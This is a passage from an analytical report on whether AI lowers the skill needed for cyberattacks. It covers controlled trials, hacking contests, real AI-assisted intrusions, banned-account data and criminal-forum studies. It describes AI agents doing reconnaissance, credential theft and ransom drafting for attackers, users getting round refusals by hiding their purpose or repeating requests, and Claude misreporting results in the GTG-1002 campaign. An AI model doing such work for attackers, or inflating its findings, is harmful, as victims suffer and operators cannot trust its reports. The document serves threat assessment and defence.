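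### A trial with chatbots

In RAND's randomised trial for the UK AI Security Institute, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026, Aguirre and colleagues tested much better models: OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The 157 participants, half of whom had AI, ranged from novices to a more technical tier that included people with some cybersecurity background. The trial did not compare novices with expert hackers because the institute was interested in lower-skilled attackers.

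Participants had eight hours to work on three attack chains of increasing difficulty. Each chain was a series of questions leading to a complete operation. The tasks involved network operations, exploiting operating systems, and finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities.

On the easiest chain, AI raised the share of novices who finished by 18 percentage points and the share of technical participants who finished by 5. AI may therefore help the least skilled most, but the trial's estimates of uplift in finishing a chain were generally too uncertain to distinguish from chance. If half the participants were novices, an 18-point gain would mean about seven more people finishing. The 13-point difference between the two groups is even less certain, because it combines the errors of both estimates.

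A chatbot was not enough to get participants through the harder chains, but it may have helped them in ways that the number of finishers doesn't reflect.

Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI than without it, and technical participants were 1.4 times faster. These differences were not statistically significant either, and they exclude everyone who failed. If AI helped some slower novices finish instead of giving up, their times would lower the AI group's average speed, and the comparison would understate how much AI helped.

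Aguirre and colleagues attribute the novices' early "onboarding" gains to a mix of basic knowledge and motivation to continue. It would be useful to know how much each contributed, because a volunteer in an experiment can give up without losing anything, while a criminal who expects to be paid may already have plenty of motivation. The RAND team treats motivation as a threat and advises companies to prepare for attackers who persist for longer.

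The models also refused requests from half the participants with AI, and 40% of those participants (roughly 16 people, or a fifth of everyone with AI) had to follow up at least three times. The trial therefore measured uplift from models with their safeguards in place, and the same models might have helped more without them.

Refusals may hold back unskilled users more than skilled ones. Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, studied 41 participants in a live university hacking contest and found that 91% of the errors caused by safeguards occurred in the chat logs of people with little experience using AI for security. One of them had simply asked for a target's social security number. If this pattern holds elsewhere, safeguards slightly raise the skill needed to misuse AI.

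### Getting further without finishing

Chatbots can help people make progress without helping many of them finish. *Script Kiddie Uplift*, a 2026 ICLR workshop paper by Che, Poveda and colleagues, measured how many steps novices completed in eight tasks that a script kiddie might realistically attempt. In 101 attempts by 38 novices, people with code written by mid-2025 models got 0.88 steps further on average than people with only the internet. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.16 to 1.71 steps.

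A second analysis compared the results task by task and was less conclusive. It estimated a 59% chance that a randomly chosen person with the code would do better than a randomly chosen person without it, where 50% would mean no difference. The interval ran from 46% to 72%. Eight tasks are too few for this kind of analysis to detect a modest effect reliably.

Getting a step further through an attack can make little difference to whether a novice finishes it. Suppose an attack has six steps and a novice has a 50% chance of getting through each one. The novice completes about one step on average and finishes the attack 1.6% of the time. If AI raises the chance to 75% on the first two steps only, the novice completes almost 0.9 more steps on average but still finishes only 3.5% of the time.

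If AI instead raises the chance to 95% on every step, the novice finishes 74% of the time. AI that helps with every step can therefore turn near-certain failure into likely success, even if an earlier version that helped only at the start seemed to make little difference. Something like this may have happened between RAND's two studies.

### The same challenges with an agent

Sperisen and colleagues later had Claude Code solve the same challenges, each in under an hour and all for less than $20, but several conditions had changed.

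| | Trial with participants | Re-run with an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Models | o3, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and others | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 |
| Form of AI | Chatbot | Agent that runs commands and reads the results |
| Who carried out the steps | The participant | The software |
| Who gave the instructions | Novices and technical participants | RAND's researchers |
| Comparison without AI | Yes | No |

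RAND's researchers wrote the prompts for the re-run themselves, so it was not a trial with novices, despite its title, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*. The prompts contained no hacking knowledge, which is good evidence that a user would not need any for these challenges. But the researchers knew how to install Claude Code, could recognise a process that had hung, and knew that each challenge had a solution. A novice who sees the screen stop moving might wait for an hour or conclude that the attack is impossible.

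These remaining skills are fairly ordinary. Sperisen and colleagues acknowledge that some non-technical people may find installing Claude Code daunting, but point out that a chatbot can help them. A person who can follow installation instructions could probably have obtained similar results. We don't know what share of novices would succeed, because nobody in the re-run was a novice.

The RAND team noticed that one model built on progress a different model had already made on a target, which saved time and money. The team considers this a warning that an agent might exploit what remains of an earlier intrusion on a real system if the owners only partly cleaned it up. The later model also had an easier task than a participant who started from an untouched system, so the summary costs and times may be slightly too low, although a few dollars more would not change the conclusion.

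### Better models or better tools?

The university contest that Tang and colleagues studied helps separate the effect of the model from the effect of the tools. It had 17 new challenges and lasted 24 hours. The researchers gave participants an assistant that used three Claude models, and ran four agent systems on the same challenges with the same models. The agents had up to three attempts at each challenge.

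| Agent system | Solved with Haiku 3.5 | Solved with Opus 4.1 | Solved with Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 1 of 17 | 2 of 17 | 3 of 17 |
| NYU agent | 3 of 17 | 4 of 17 | 7 of 17 |
| Claude Code | 3 of 17 | 8 of 17 | 11 of 17 |
| Proprietary security agent | 3 of 17 | 10 of 17 | 12 of 17 |

Good scaffolding made almost no difference to the weakest model, but it quadrupled the number of challenges that Sonnet 4.5 solved. The two best scaffolds let the model install whatever software it needed and type commands directly, while the others restricted it to a fixed set of tools. Better models and better tools therefore seem to reinforce each other, and both probably contributed to RAND's later result.

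RAND's participants had used Opus 4.1 as a chatbot. Inside Claude Code, the same model solved 8 of the contest's 17 challenges without a person directing it. The challenges were different from RAND's, so we cannot compare the scores, but the model was evidently capable of more hacking than an inexperienced user could get out of it.

*GPT-5 at CTFs* (Reworr, Petrov and Volkov, 2025) reports that GPT-5 finished 25th in one of the year's hardest hacking contests, ahead of 93% of the human competitors. The researchers remark that anyone with a ChatGPT subscription has access to this ability. But hardly any of RAND's participants finished the harder chains, although some had access to GPT-5 during the same period.

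The logs from the university contest may explain this. Before the contest, most participants said they wanted to understand commands before running them. During it, they typically ran whatever the assistant suggested and pasted back the result, with a median delay of 23 seconds. They rejected fewer than 1% of its suggestions after reviewing them. Their most common strategy was to paste in the whole challenge with an instruction such as "solve this". They were mainly passing text between the model and the computer, a slow step that an agent doesn't need.

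The best agent scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, enough for second place among the human teams. It ran for about four hours and cost $95 in model use. Most teams had more than one person and the whole 24 hours, minus time to eat and sleep.

Models also improved quickly between RAND's two studies. In *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (Macaulay, Bouabid and colleagues, 2026), experienced players describe a sudden jump in model performance around January and February 2026. The paper links the jump mainly to longer context windows, which let a model process a whole challenge together with a long record of its own work. RAND's trial ended just as that jump was beginning.

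People who don't follow the field closely can miss such changes. Before one beginners' contest, the organisers told Macaulay and colleagues that language models weren't much help and that the contest needed no AI policy. Afterwards, the researchers built an agent that solved twenty of the contest's challenges in under ten minutes.

### Does AI level skill or multiply it?

AI could level skill, by helping novices more than experts, or multiply expertise, by helping experts more. Levelling would mainly bring in new attackers, while multiplying expertise would make existing attackers more productive.

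RAND's trial and *Script Kiddie Uplift* both tentatively suggest that AI narrows the gap between weaker and stronger participants. Among the novices who completed tasks both with and without AI-written code, those below the 60th percentile closed 47% of the gap to the top performers on average. Some of this may be regression to the mean, because people who do badly on one task have often had bad luck as well as low ability, and tend to do better on the next task without help. Top performers also have less room to improve.

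The largest body of data comes from NeuroGrid, a 72-hour contest that the training company Hack The Box ran in November 2025. Human-only teams and AI teams, in which a human oversaw an agent, attempted the same 36 challenges. Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*, a briefing for security executives, reports that the AI teams' solve rate was 3.2 times the human teams'. Among the top 5% of teams, the ratio was 1.69.

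People have drawn opposite conclusions from these results. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* emphasises that the AI teams' advantage was largest among lower-ranked teams, which suggests that AI narrows the skill gap. SecurityBrief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) argues that AI widens it, because the best AI teams were about four times as fast as the best human teams, while weaker AI teams were 12.5% slower than comparable human ones and often got stuck in loops. A Hack The Box press release (2026) claims that AI "levels the playing field", but its headline is about elite teams.

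The falling ratio is weaker evidence for levelling than it seems, because a team that already solves most challenges cannot triple its score. Suppose typical human teams solve 10% of the challenges and typical AI teams 32%, while the best human teams solve 50% and the best AI teams 84.5%. The ratio falls from 3.2 to 1.69, as it did in NeuroGrid, but the gain rises from 22 percentage points to more than 34. The same results could therefore be described as levelling if we compare ratios, or as multiplying if we compare percentage-point gains.

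NeuroGrid's own solve rates show how much the choice matters:

| Difficulty | AI teams | Human teams | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very easy | 42.6% | 19.1% | 2.2 | 23.5 points |
| Easy | 20.1% | 5.9% | 3.4 | 14.2 points |

The AI teams' advantage is larger on easy challenges than on very easy ones when measured as a ratio, but smaller in percentage points. Human teams solved so few medium challenges that a small difference could produce a large ratio there, where the briefing emphasizes that the advantage "peaks" at 3.89 times.

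The headline figure of 3.2 also depends on how Hack The Box calculated it. The company averaged the ratios for individual challenges, so a challenge that very few human teams solved could raise the result considerably. Among teams that attempted at least one challenge, 87 of 120 AI teams and 441 of 958 human teams solved at least one. These successful AI teams solved 27% of the challenges, compared with 16% for the successful human teams. These figures imply that the average AI team solved about 2.7 times as many challenges as the average human team.

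Another problem with the speed results is that they include a team's time on a challenge only if the team solved it. A weak AI team might take ten hours to solve a challenge that a similar human team would never solve, and so look slow even though AI had made it more capable. The accounts also differ on average speed. The briefing puts AI teams 43% ahead, while Help Net Security describes them as marginally slower.

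Most importantly, the teams were not randomly assigned. A team that had set up an agent for a hacking contest was unlikely to consist of complete beginners, while the human-only side was open to anyone. One AI competitor was a specialist hacking agent entered by its developers. According to *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), it captured 41 of the 45 flags and won the AI contest. If the briefing ranked the two sides separately, the top 5% of AI teams was only six teams, so a few such entrants could account for much of that group's results.

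In a later contest, stronger teams were more likely to use agents. Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team*, a report on the company's 2026 competition for business security teams, lists agent accounts in 17 of the top 25 teams but only 16 of the next 75. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* observes that the people who brought agents were those who least needed help. Hack The Box acknowledges that this does not prove agents caused the better results. The count also misses anyone who used AI without registering an agent.

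Experiments give AI to novices and experts alike, so novices can show larger gains. Outside the laboratory, the gap between the two groups could still widen if experts adopt agents faster.

### One novice among the contestants

*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026), a study at the University of Klagenfurt in Austria, followed a single novice much more closely. An undergraduate, who was also one of the two researchers, used an agent framework to attempt five challenges from a national hacking contest. The student had about six years of experience running computer systems but had never done any hacking. The framework was an early version of the one that later won NeuroGrid's AI contest, and it mostly used older Claude models.

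The student solved four of the five challenges. Survey answers from 29 people who had tried the same contest suggest that an average contestant would have solved about 3.6, based on their success rates on each challenge. AI appears to have brought a computer-literate beginner to roughly the level of a typical contestant, though not always to the same speed. One beginner-level challenge took the student seven hours, partly by hand, because the framework could not use a debugging tool correctly. The surveyed contestants averaged less than two hours on it. On the hardest challenge, the student took four hours and the contestants averaged nearly eight.

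Nobody knows how the student would have done without AI. The survey respondents volunteered and reported their own times, and many of them also used AI for some of their work. Only four answered for each of the two hardest challenges. The result suggests that AI may help a systems engineer learn hacking, but many would-be criminals have far less than six years of experience with computers.

The university contest also suggests that skill with AI can partly replace skill in hacking. Of the participants with little hacking expertise but a lot of AI expertise, 91% completed more than one challenge, while 85% of those with neither completed at most one. However, the groups were small, and Tang and colleagues measured AI expertise by how many security challenges a person had solved with AI, so the "AI experts" had also practised hacking.

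At least one participant, who reported no experience in any of the contest's subjects, learned what to ask by repeatedly having the assistant explain things and using the answers in later requests. With this approach, the participant got the second-highest score among the complete beginners. Other inexperienced players repeatedly submitted the same challenge, hoping for a better answer, and succeeded less often than novices overall.

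### Where expertise still helps

Both sides of the argument may be right about different tasks. When an agent can complete a task by itself, the user's hacking skill hardly affects the result. Expertise matters when the agent gets stuck or when the user is directing several agents.

In the university contest, the best agent failed five challenges. Its developers then retried those challenges with a person watching and intervening, and solved two more. In one case, the agent had used its whole budget trying to open a program that needed a display on a machine that had none. Someone with reverse-engineering experience told it to study the code instead, supplied a file that a firewall had blocked, and later prompted it to look at more of the program. The two extra solutions raised the score from 4,900 to 5,700, enough for first place.

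The person did very little work, but a novice might not have known that the agent was wasting time. Knowing when to interrupt is largely tacit knowledge. The developers also had an advantage because they had seen the agent fail.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports something similar in ordinary programming. In about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, people mostly decided what to do and Claude mostly decided how to do it. Claude did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject. Programming is only a parallel for hacking, but an intruder also has to decide what is worth doing.

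Fewer and fewer tasks need an expert. Macaulay and colleagues report that the top team at the Insomni'hack contest solved 27 of 30 challenges with AI. Of the other three, one involved a file of about eight gigabytes that the AI tools could not take in, one involved a game on a physical console, and one required players to manipulate the organisers in person. None of these obstacles has much to do with traditional hacking expertise. For standard technical challenges, the evidence now suggests that AI narrows the gap between novices and experts, although people who know the field still work faster and have better judgement.

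### Practice targets do not fight back

An important limitation of all these experiments is that nobody was defending the targets. Contestants could fail as often as time allowed, but a real intruder may trigger an alarm. Defenders can then disconnect the computer, change the passwords and look for other signs of the intrusion.

This could matter most to novices, who appear to rely on AI to try many things quickly. On the challenge that took seven hours, the Klagenfurt student went through 19 unsuccessful strategies, while the surveyed contestants averaged about four. If each failure had a 10% chance of alerting a defender, someone who failed four times would escape notice 66% of the time, but someone who failed 19 times would escape only 14% of the time. An expert's advantage over a novice with an agent might therefore be larger against a defended network than in a contest.

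But many real systems have nobody watching them. Sperisen and colleagues think it is reasonable to assume that unskilled people can already use an agent to exploit many unpatched systems, or will be able to very soon. An attacker who doesn't care which company they rob can also move on to another after setting off an alarm. The criminals who used Cairn didn't need most of their attempts to succeed.

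A contest also leaves out some of the work of a real attack, so finishing a challenge in under an hour doesn't show that the player could complete a crime that quickly. The organisers choose the target and make sure it contains a weakness, and players know they have succeeded when they find a hidden piece of text. An intruder in a company's network has to work out which files are valuable and find a way to profit from them.

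Harder practice systems can correct some of this, but models are starting to complete those too. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview has completed both of its simulated networks, including the one that earlier models had failed to complete. Adding the defenders that Sperisen and colleagues call for would cost much more, and the results would depend on the defenders' skill and whether they had AI too.

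## Who is behind real AI-assisted intrusions and malware?

Real intrusions include conditions that practice systems leave out, but there is no control group of similar attackers working without AI. Investigators have to judge an operator's ability from chat logs, code and mistakes. The operators they have studied include a man with no technical background, a state espionage team and an attacker whose skill is still in dispute.

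### The first cases, 2023 to 2025

In October 2024 a Tokyo court gave a 25-year-old man a suspended prison sentence for creating malware with the help of chatbots. He is the clearest example of a novice among these cases, with no background in IT according to Japanese press reports. In 2023 he questioned several free chatbots without revealing his purpose, then combined their answers into a program meant to encrypt a victim's files and demand payment. The police knew of no damage from the program.

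The ransomware seller in Anthropic's August 2025 report also depended on AI for the core of the program, but went further by putting it on the market. It is unclear how many people bought it or whether any buyer extorted anyone.

In the same report, the operator who used Claude Code against at least 17 organisations went on to demand ransoms, some above $500,000, and threatened to publish the victims' data. The victims included healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The agent looked for ways in, collected passwords, picked out files worth stealing, studied the victims' finances to suggest a ransom, and drafted the ransom notes. The operator set the goal and gave the agent a file of preferred attack methods, which a complete beginner probably wouldn't have. Anthropic compared the results to those of a whole criminal team. That comparison is mainly about the amount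 of work done, so it doesn't show how much of the hacking the operator could have done alone.

In November 2025 Anthropic reported an espionage campaign that it calls GTG-1002 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about thirty organisations and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, while people stepped in for four to six important decisions per campaign, such as which data to take. That would leave 10% to 20% of the work for people, so the same staff could run at most five to ten times as many operations. The real increase was probably smaller, because Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a discovery, and someone had to check its results.

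*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) reports that this group stood out among the misusers Anthropic has caught because of its scaffolding, software that joined its attack techniques into a continuous operation. The group connected Claude Code to open-source security tools and used 30 techniques, but several users whom Anthropic considers low-risk used at least as many. Somebody had to design the scaffolding, and a state-sponsored group presumably had people who could.

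### Two operators in early 2026

In January 2026 the security company Check Point described VoidLink, an unusually advanced piece of malware for Linux cloud servers. Check Point concluded that one person had built it with a coding agent, producing about 88,000 lines of code in under a week, although it looked like the work of a well-funded group. The evidence included planning documents that the developer had accidentally exposed. These set out a schedule of up to thirty weeks for three teams, but an AI model wrote them, so they are a poor guide to the time saved. Check Point knew of no victims at the time. It judged the developer to be highly capable. In this case the developer supplied the expertise and used AI for work that would otherwise have required colleagues.

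A month later, Amazon reported on a much less skilled attacker. Between 11 January and 18 February, a Russian-speaking operator, or possibly a small group, broke into more than 600 FortiGate devices in over 55 countries. These devices protect the edge of company networks. The attacker got in through login pages that were open to the internet and had weak passwords and no second login step, without exploiting any flaw in the devices' software. The attacker used commercial AI services to help plan the attacks and write the tools.

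Amazon judged that the attacker had limited skills of their own, and found that they usually gave up on well-defended networks and moved on to easier ones. AI let them attack more networks but did not make them an expert. They could still do a lot of harm, because some of their activity inside victims' networks looked like preparation for ransomware.

### The South Korean bank breaches

It is uncertain how many attackers were behind the break-ins at South Korean banks first reported on 30 September 2026, or how skilled they were. Within a week, breaches at seven or more institutions had reportedly exposed the personal data of at least 68,000 people, according to *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026). President Lee Jae Myung said there were signs that AI agents had carried out some of the attacks, and that it was now "possible to use AI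 to hack with ease even without specialized skills".

The best technical evidence comes from *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026), by the American security company CrowdStrike. *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (Coker, 2026) describes how the investigators traced the attacks to a single internet address. The server there held the AI tool ARTEX and a file of instructions in Chinese for how a language model should carry out penetration tests, which are normally practice attacks that a system's owner has authorised. The file included a second address in Hong Kong, where the attacker had left histories of Claude Code sessions in folders that anyone could open.

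ARTEX is a free agent that a Chinese security engineer released on the code-sharing site GitHub in 2026. Lee (2026), in *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis*, explains that it can look for weaknesses and plan a route of attack. It has no language model of its own, so the user has to connect one. This attacker mainly used DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, and also ran Claude Code sessions on two other companies' models, GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6. Probably none of the AI developers could see the whole campaign.

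According to Coker, the attacker relied on ARTEX to find vulnerabilities and break into particular services. The attacker entered one bank through a service that let brokers check on loan applications, and another through a system that helped employees work from their phones. The human chose the industry and the country, set up the servers, and either wrote the instructions or got them elsewhere.

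The human also had to sell the data, and apparently didn't know how. Claims Journal's *South Korean Banks Likely Hacked By China-Based Actor With AI Agent* (2026), a Reuters report, says that the attacker asked Claude where criminals usually sell stolen Korean data and wanted help finding Telegram groups that trade in it. An experienced thief of Korean data would presumably have had buyers already, but a skilled hacker who was new to the country might have asked the same question.

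### How skilled was the bank attacker?

In one of the recovered sessions, the user asked for a résumé for a 26-year-old security researcher educated at South China University of Technology and living in Maoming, in Guangdong province. If these details truthfully describe the attacker, the attacker had relevant training, and the president's remark fits the case badly.

The details may well be false. *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026) reports that the user first entered a birth date in September 2007, which would make them 19. The user could have been a beginner inflating their credentials or a criminal inventing a job applicant. *CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that CrowdStrike cannot firmly link the details to the attacker. When Reuters called a phone number from CrowdStrike's report, the man who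 answered said he knew nothing about the matter.

The other clues are just as ambiguous. By 8 October, police had found 28 internet addresses connected to the attacks, most of them used to hide where the attacks came from. Whoever did this still left the chat histories open to anyone who found the server. This could be a novice following advice, but skilled people also make careless mistakes, as VoidLink's developer did.

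Such carelessness also affects which operators we know about. Investigators could read the files of VoidLink's developer, the criminals who used Cairn and the Korean attacker because each had left something exposed. We know much less about operators who secure their servers, and they may be more skilled on average.

Adam Meyers, who leads CrowdStrike's work on tracking attackers, said the case was significant because AI lets one person attack many organisations in a very short time. The evidence supports this claim about labour better than it supports the president's claim about skill. Even so, the police were still considering whether an organised group was responsible.

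The president may still be right about what is possible. Users of RAND's agent needed no hacking knowledge when it attacked practice targets, and whoever attacked the banks did not have to build an agent. But we can't tell whether this attacker had the skill to carry out the attack without one.

### What later inquiries found

By 14 October regulators had counted 16 affected firms and about 100,000 exposed records, according to *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records* (Park, 2026). The list had grown to include savings banks, lenders, online investment firms and cryptocurrency businesses. Regulators had not established whether the same group was behind all the breaches.

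AI may have helped the attacker get into many firms, but most of the data came from two of them. Yegaram Savings Bank reported about 40,000 people affected and Shinhan Bank about 25,000, together around two thirds of the total if each record belongs to a different person. KB Kookmin Bank reported 119 and Hana Bank 89.

Many financial firms were also easier to attack than one might expect. Regulators inspected 555 of them and found security deficiencies at 130, or 23.4%. Common problems included missing updates, no round-the-clock monitoring, and weak checks on who could use externally accessible systems. If every deficient firm had an exploitable weakness, an attacker trying firms at random would have to examine about 68 to find 16 vulnerable ones. A patient person could do that by hand, but an agent could do it much faster. The attacker probably had to examine more than 68, because some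 deficiencies, such as a lack of night-time monitoring, don't give an intruder a way in. Recognising which gaps are exploitable also takes skill, which ARTEX may have supplied.

Regulators found no evidence that account or card numbers had leaked. The stolen data could still help fraudsters, because Shinhan's included customers' names, phone numbers, incomes and loan limits. A caller who knows that someone has been asking about a loan, and roughly how large, has most of what they need to sound convincing. On 6 October the Financial Services Commission warned customers to expect phishing and loan scams.

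*Banks race to ramp up AI defenses as deposits fall after cyberattacks* (Park, 2026) reports that demand deposits at the five largest banks fell from 675.5 trillion won on 30 September to 655.4 trillion on 11 October. This is a drop of 3%, although deposits also fluctuate for reasons unrelated to the cyberattacks. The heads of the same five banks apologised or promised better security when parliament questioned them on 19 October, according to *CEOs of major banks grilled at Assembly audit over AI cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026).

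Investigators may never identify the attacker. South Korean financial firms have reported 18 suspected overseas attacks since 2024, and authorities have identified the attackers in only two, according to The Korea Times' *Attackers unidentified in most hacking attacks on financial firms* (2026). Both were ransomware gangs, which have to contact their victims to get paid, while a thief who quietly sells data does not.

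ARTEX's developer withdrew it on 8 October because of the misuse, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese developer makes Artex AI agent closed-source after South Korean bank hack* (2026). That makes the tool harder for newcomers to find but doesn't remove copies people have already downloaded. Three weeks later, CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) reported that an espionage group had also used ARTEX, along with DeepSeek and another commercial model, against several high-value targets. The campaign may have begun before the withdrawal.

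By autumn 2026, spies and what may have been a lone criminal were both using a free package, whereas GTG-1002 had put together its own scaffolding only a year earlier. This repeats the script-kiddie pattern of the 1990s, and it means investigators can't infer much about an attacker's ability from the sophistication of the tool.

### What 832 banned accounts add

Famous cases are a poor guide to ordinary misuse. Guru and colleagues studied a broader sample of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They compared each user's actions with MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attack techniques, and recorded 13,873 matches.

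| What the user did with AI | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Tried to avoid detection, by any technique | 84.4% |
| Developed malware or other attack tools | 69% |
| Disguised files or code | 64.7% |
| Collected data from a computer | 55.9% |
| Moved from one computer to others in a network | 6.5% |

Most of these users wanted help with preparation. Only 54 used AI for the last step in the table, known as lateral movement. That step is usually important because the first computer an intruder reaches rarely holds what they want.

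The low figure for lateral movement doesn't mean that Claude was bad at it, because many of these users may never have got inside a network. A person needs that access for lateral movement, but can ask for malware without having a victim. Other users may have switched to conventional tools or lost their accounts first. A lack of suitable software is a less likely explanation, since 80% of the users had misused Claude Code.

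To compare the accounts, Anthropic gave each one a score from 0 to 100, the sum of three components: the threat the user poses, how much the model contributed to the harm requested, and the actual or potential impact. Traditional risk formulas instead multiply their factors, so a zero for any factor makes the whole risk zero.

Suppose an inexperienced user accidentally produces malware that can spread by itself while experimenting with a coding agent. With three equally weighted components, this user might get 0 out of 10 for threat, 9 for the model's contribution and 9 for potential impact. Multiplying these gives zero, while adding them gives 18 out of 30, equivalent to 60 on Anthropic's scale. Addition suits Anthropic's purpose because the company wants to notice such cases. But the score measures how worrying an account's use of AI is, not how likely an attack is to succeed, so an account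 can score high without harming anyone.

### Did misusers become more dangerous?

The share of accounts that scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the study period to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues interpret this as users moving from preparation to live operations without having to become more skilled, though they acknowledge that better detection may have contributed.

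Only a large change in detection could explain the whole rise. There were about 0.5 riskier accounts for every low-risk account in the first half, and about 1.3 in the second. If the underlying population of misusers had stayed the same, Anthropic would have had to become about 2.5 times better at catching riskier users relative to low-risk ones. That is a large change for half a year, but possible for a company whose investigators concentrate on the worst cases.

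The study also includes only accounts with enough detail to classify. An agent's session tends to leave a longer record than a few questions to a chatbot, so the growing use of agents could have brought more high-risk accounts into the sample even if Anthropic's detection had stayed the same.

Users' behavior changed modestly in ways that fit Anthropic's interpretation. Searching for accounts on a compromised system became 8.9% more common and automated data theft 6.2% more common, while tool development fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%. The typical user used 16 techniques in both halves. These shifts look small next to a jump from 33% to 56%, although a small rise in scores can push many accounts over a threshold if they were already close to it.

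The mix of users Anthropic catches probably became riskier, but the study doesn't show by how much. A larger share of high-risk users doesn't mean that the total number of attackers grew, because the share would also rise if low-risk users left.

### Does the attacker's skill still matter?

Anthropic's investigators estimated each user's technical skill, which formed part of the study's score. Because a score that includes skill will automatically correlate with skill, they removed the estimate from the score and compared it with what was left. The correlation was 0.28, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring it gives 0.08, so differences in skill account for only about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score.

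Guru and colleagues conclude that orchestration, rather than skill, now separates high-risk users from low-risk ones. Orchestration means linking many steps into an operation that runs largely by itself. Their main example is GTG-1002, which got the maximum score of 100.

A weak correlation could also arise because two effects of skill partly cancel out. An expert may do more damage than a beginner, which would raise the score, but may also need less help from the model, which would lower it.

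Judging someone's ability from their conversations with an AI is also hard, as the résumé in the Korean case shows. Rating errors make a correlation look weaker than it is. For example, if half the variation in the skill ratings and a fifth of the variation in the other scores were noise, the true correlation would be about 0.44.

The conclusion also depends on what "skill" means. Building software that coordinates an attack takes ability, though not the ability to find a vulnerability by hand. An operator who downloads ARTEX avoids most of that work. The study's data end in March 2026, when such packages were presumably less common, so later accounts might show an even weaker link with skill.

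Users who moved through networks with AI's help had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Guru and colleagues found no better marker of a high-risk user. Some of the gap probably comes from how the score is calculated, because it counts potential impact, which should be higher when someone is moving through a network. Even so, this behavior is a more useful warning sign for investigators than the user's apparent expertise.

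All of these accounts also belonged to people who chose Claude and got caught. A capable operator might prefer a model that no company monitors, or split the work among several providers. The Korean attacker did most of the hacking with DeepSeek, so even a complete record of their Claude use would leave out the main part of the campaign.

### How much AI-assisted malware reaches a victim?

AI companies mostly see malware being written, while security companies can see where it ends up. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that only 12 of 405 malware samples linked to AI (3%) had reached production machines, the computers that organisations use for their actual work.

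The two studies cover different people and different software, so we can't divide one figure by the other. But together they suggest that many more people build malware with AI than succeed in using it, which still requires someone to get it past a victim's defences. The Japanese man's program fits this pattern, and so did VoidLink when Check Point first described it.

The 3% would be more informative beside the equivalent figure for malware written without AI, much of which also never reaches a victim. The 3% could be too low, because analysts can link a sample to AI only if traces of its use remain, and careful authors can remove them. Even a low percentage can mean many infections, because a single successful program can infect thousands of computers.

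The bigger problem with counting malware is that an agent can break in without any, by using a stolen password or sending requests to a badly protected service. A bank could lose thousands of customers' records this way, and Unit 42's count would not include the attack because the agent left no malicious file behind.

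## Do ordinary cybercriminals use AI to make up for missing skill?

Most people who try to make money from cybercrime never appear in an incident report, but many discuss their work on forums, where they trade tools, ask for help and complain about failed schemes. Up to mid-2026, these discussions contained little evidence that AI was turning beginners into capable hackers, although AI developers' records suggest that it sometimes did.

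### What forum users said about AI

Hughes, Collier and Thomas published the largest study of these discussions in March 2026 and have since revised it. They searched CrimeBB, an academic collection of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums, for words such as "GPT", "Claude" and "vibe coding" (getting AI to write software from plain-language instructions). They found 97,895 threads started between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and 10 December 2025. They coded about 3,200 of these by hand, and one researcher read more than 20,000 further discussions.

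The researchers drew 600 of the coded threads at random, half of them after sorting the collection by topic. A language model picked the other 2,600 by searching for discussion of vibe coding. Using only the model's selection would have made vibe coding look like the main topic, when it was a fairly small one. The model also labelled 106 threads as accounts of AI helping somebody past a barrier. That label could have been used to count beginners' successes, but the researchers discarded such specific labels because the model got them wrong almost every time.

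People who could already program got the most from AI. They used it to write routine code and fix errors, often in legal jobs or hobby projects, and said that users had to know what to ask for and how to spot mistakes. Beginners mostly did better with ready-made scripts than with AI. Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of anyone using AI to discover a new vulnerability or meaningfully improve malware. When one user posted a method for disguising malware with an AI model's help, another replied that security analysts would find such work easy to deal with.

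These users are not neutral judges. Skill earns respect on hacking forums, so experienced members have a reason to insist that AI is useless without it. Forum users have also said that the people who run "booter" services aren't real hackers, but those services still knock websites offline.

Automation caught on in less technical work. People who run large numbers of fake accounts have long tried to make them look human, and they used language models to vary what the accounts wrote. Others used AI to fill spam websites, write e-books, or chat with people who thought they were in a romantic or sexual relationship. One seller of fake relationships replied to customers in a cloned voice and used live deepfake video calls only in special cases. Most of these schemes still took a lot of human editing and account management, and some earned only a few hundred dollars a week. Some romance scammers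 complained that they had fewer victims because lonely people were turning to chatbots for company.

Hughes and colleagues saw almost no trade in AI agents for running servers, managing botnets or cashing out stolen money. *All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap on Dread, a large dark-web forum. The team searched posts from February 2018 to January 2026 in nine fraud-related communities for AI products and terms such as "deepfake".

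| Community on Dread | Posts and comments mentioning AI | Share of the community's total |
|---|---|---|
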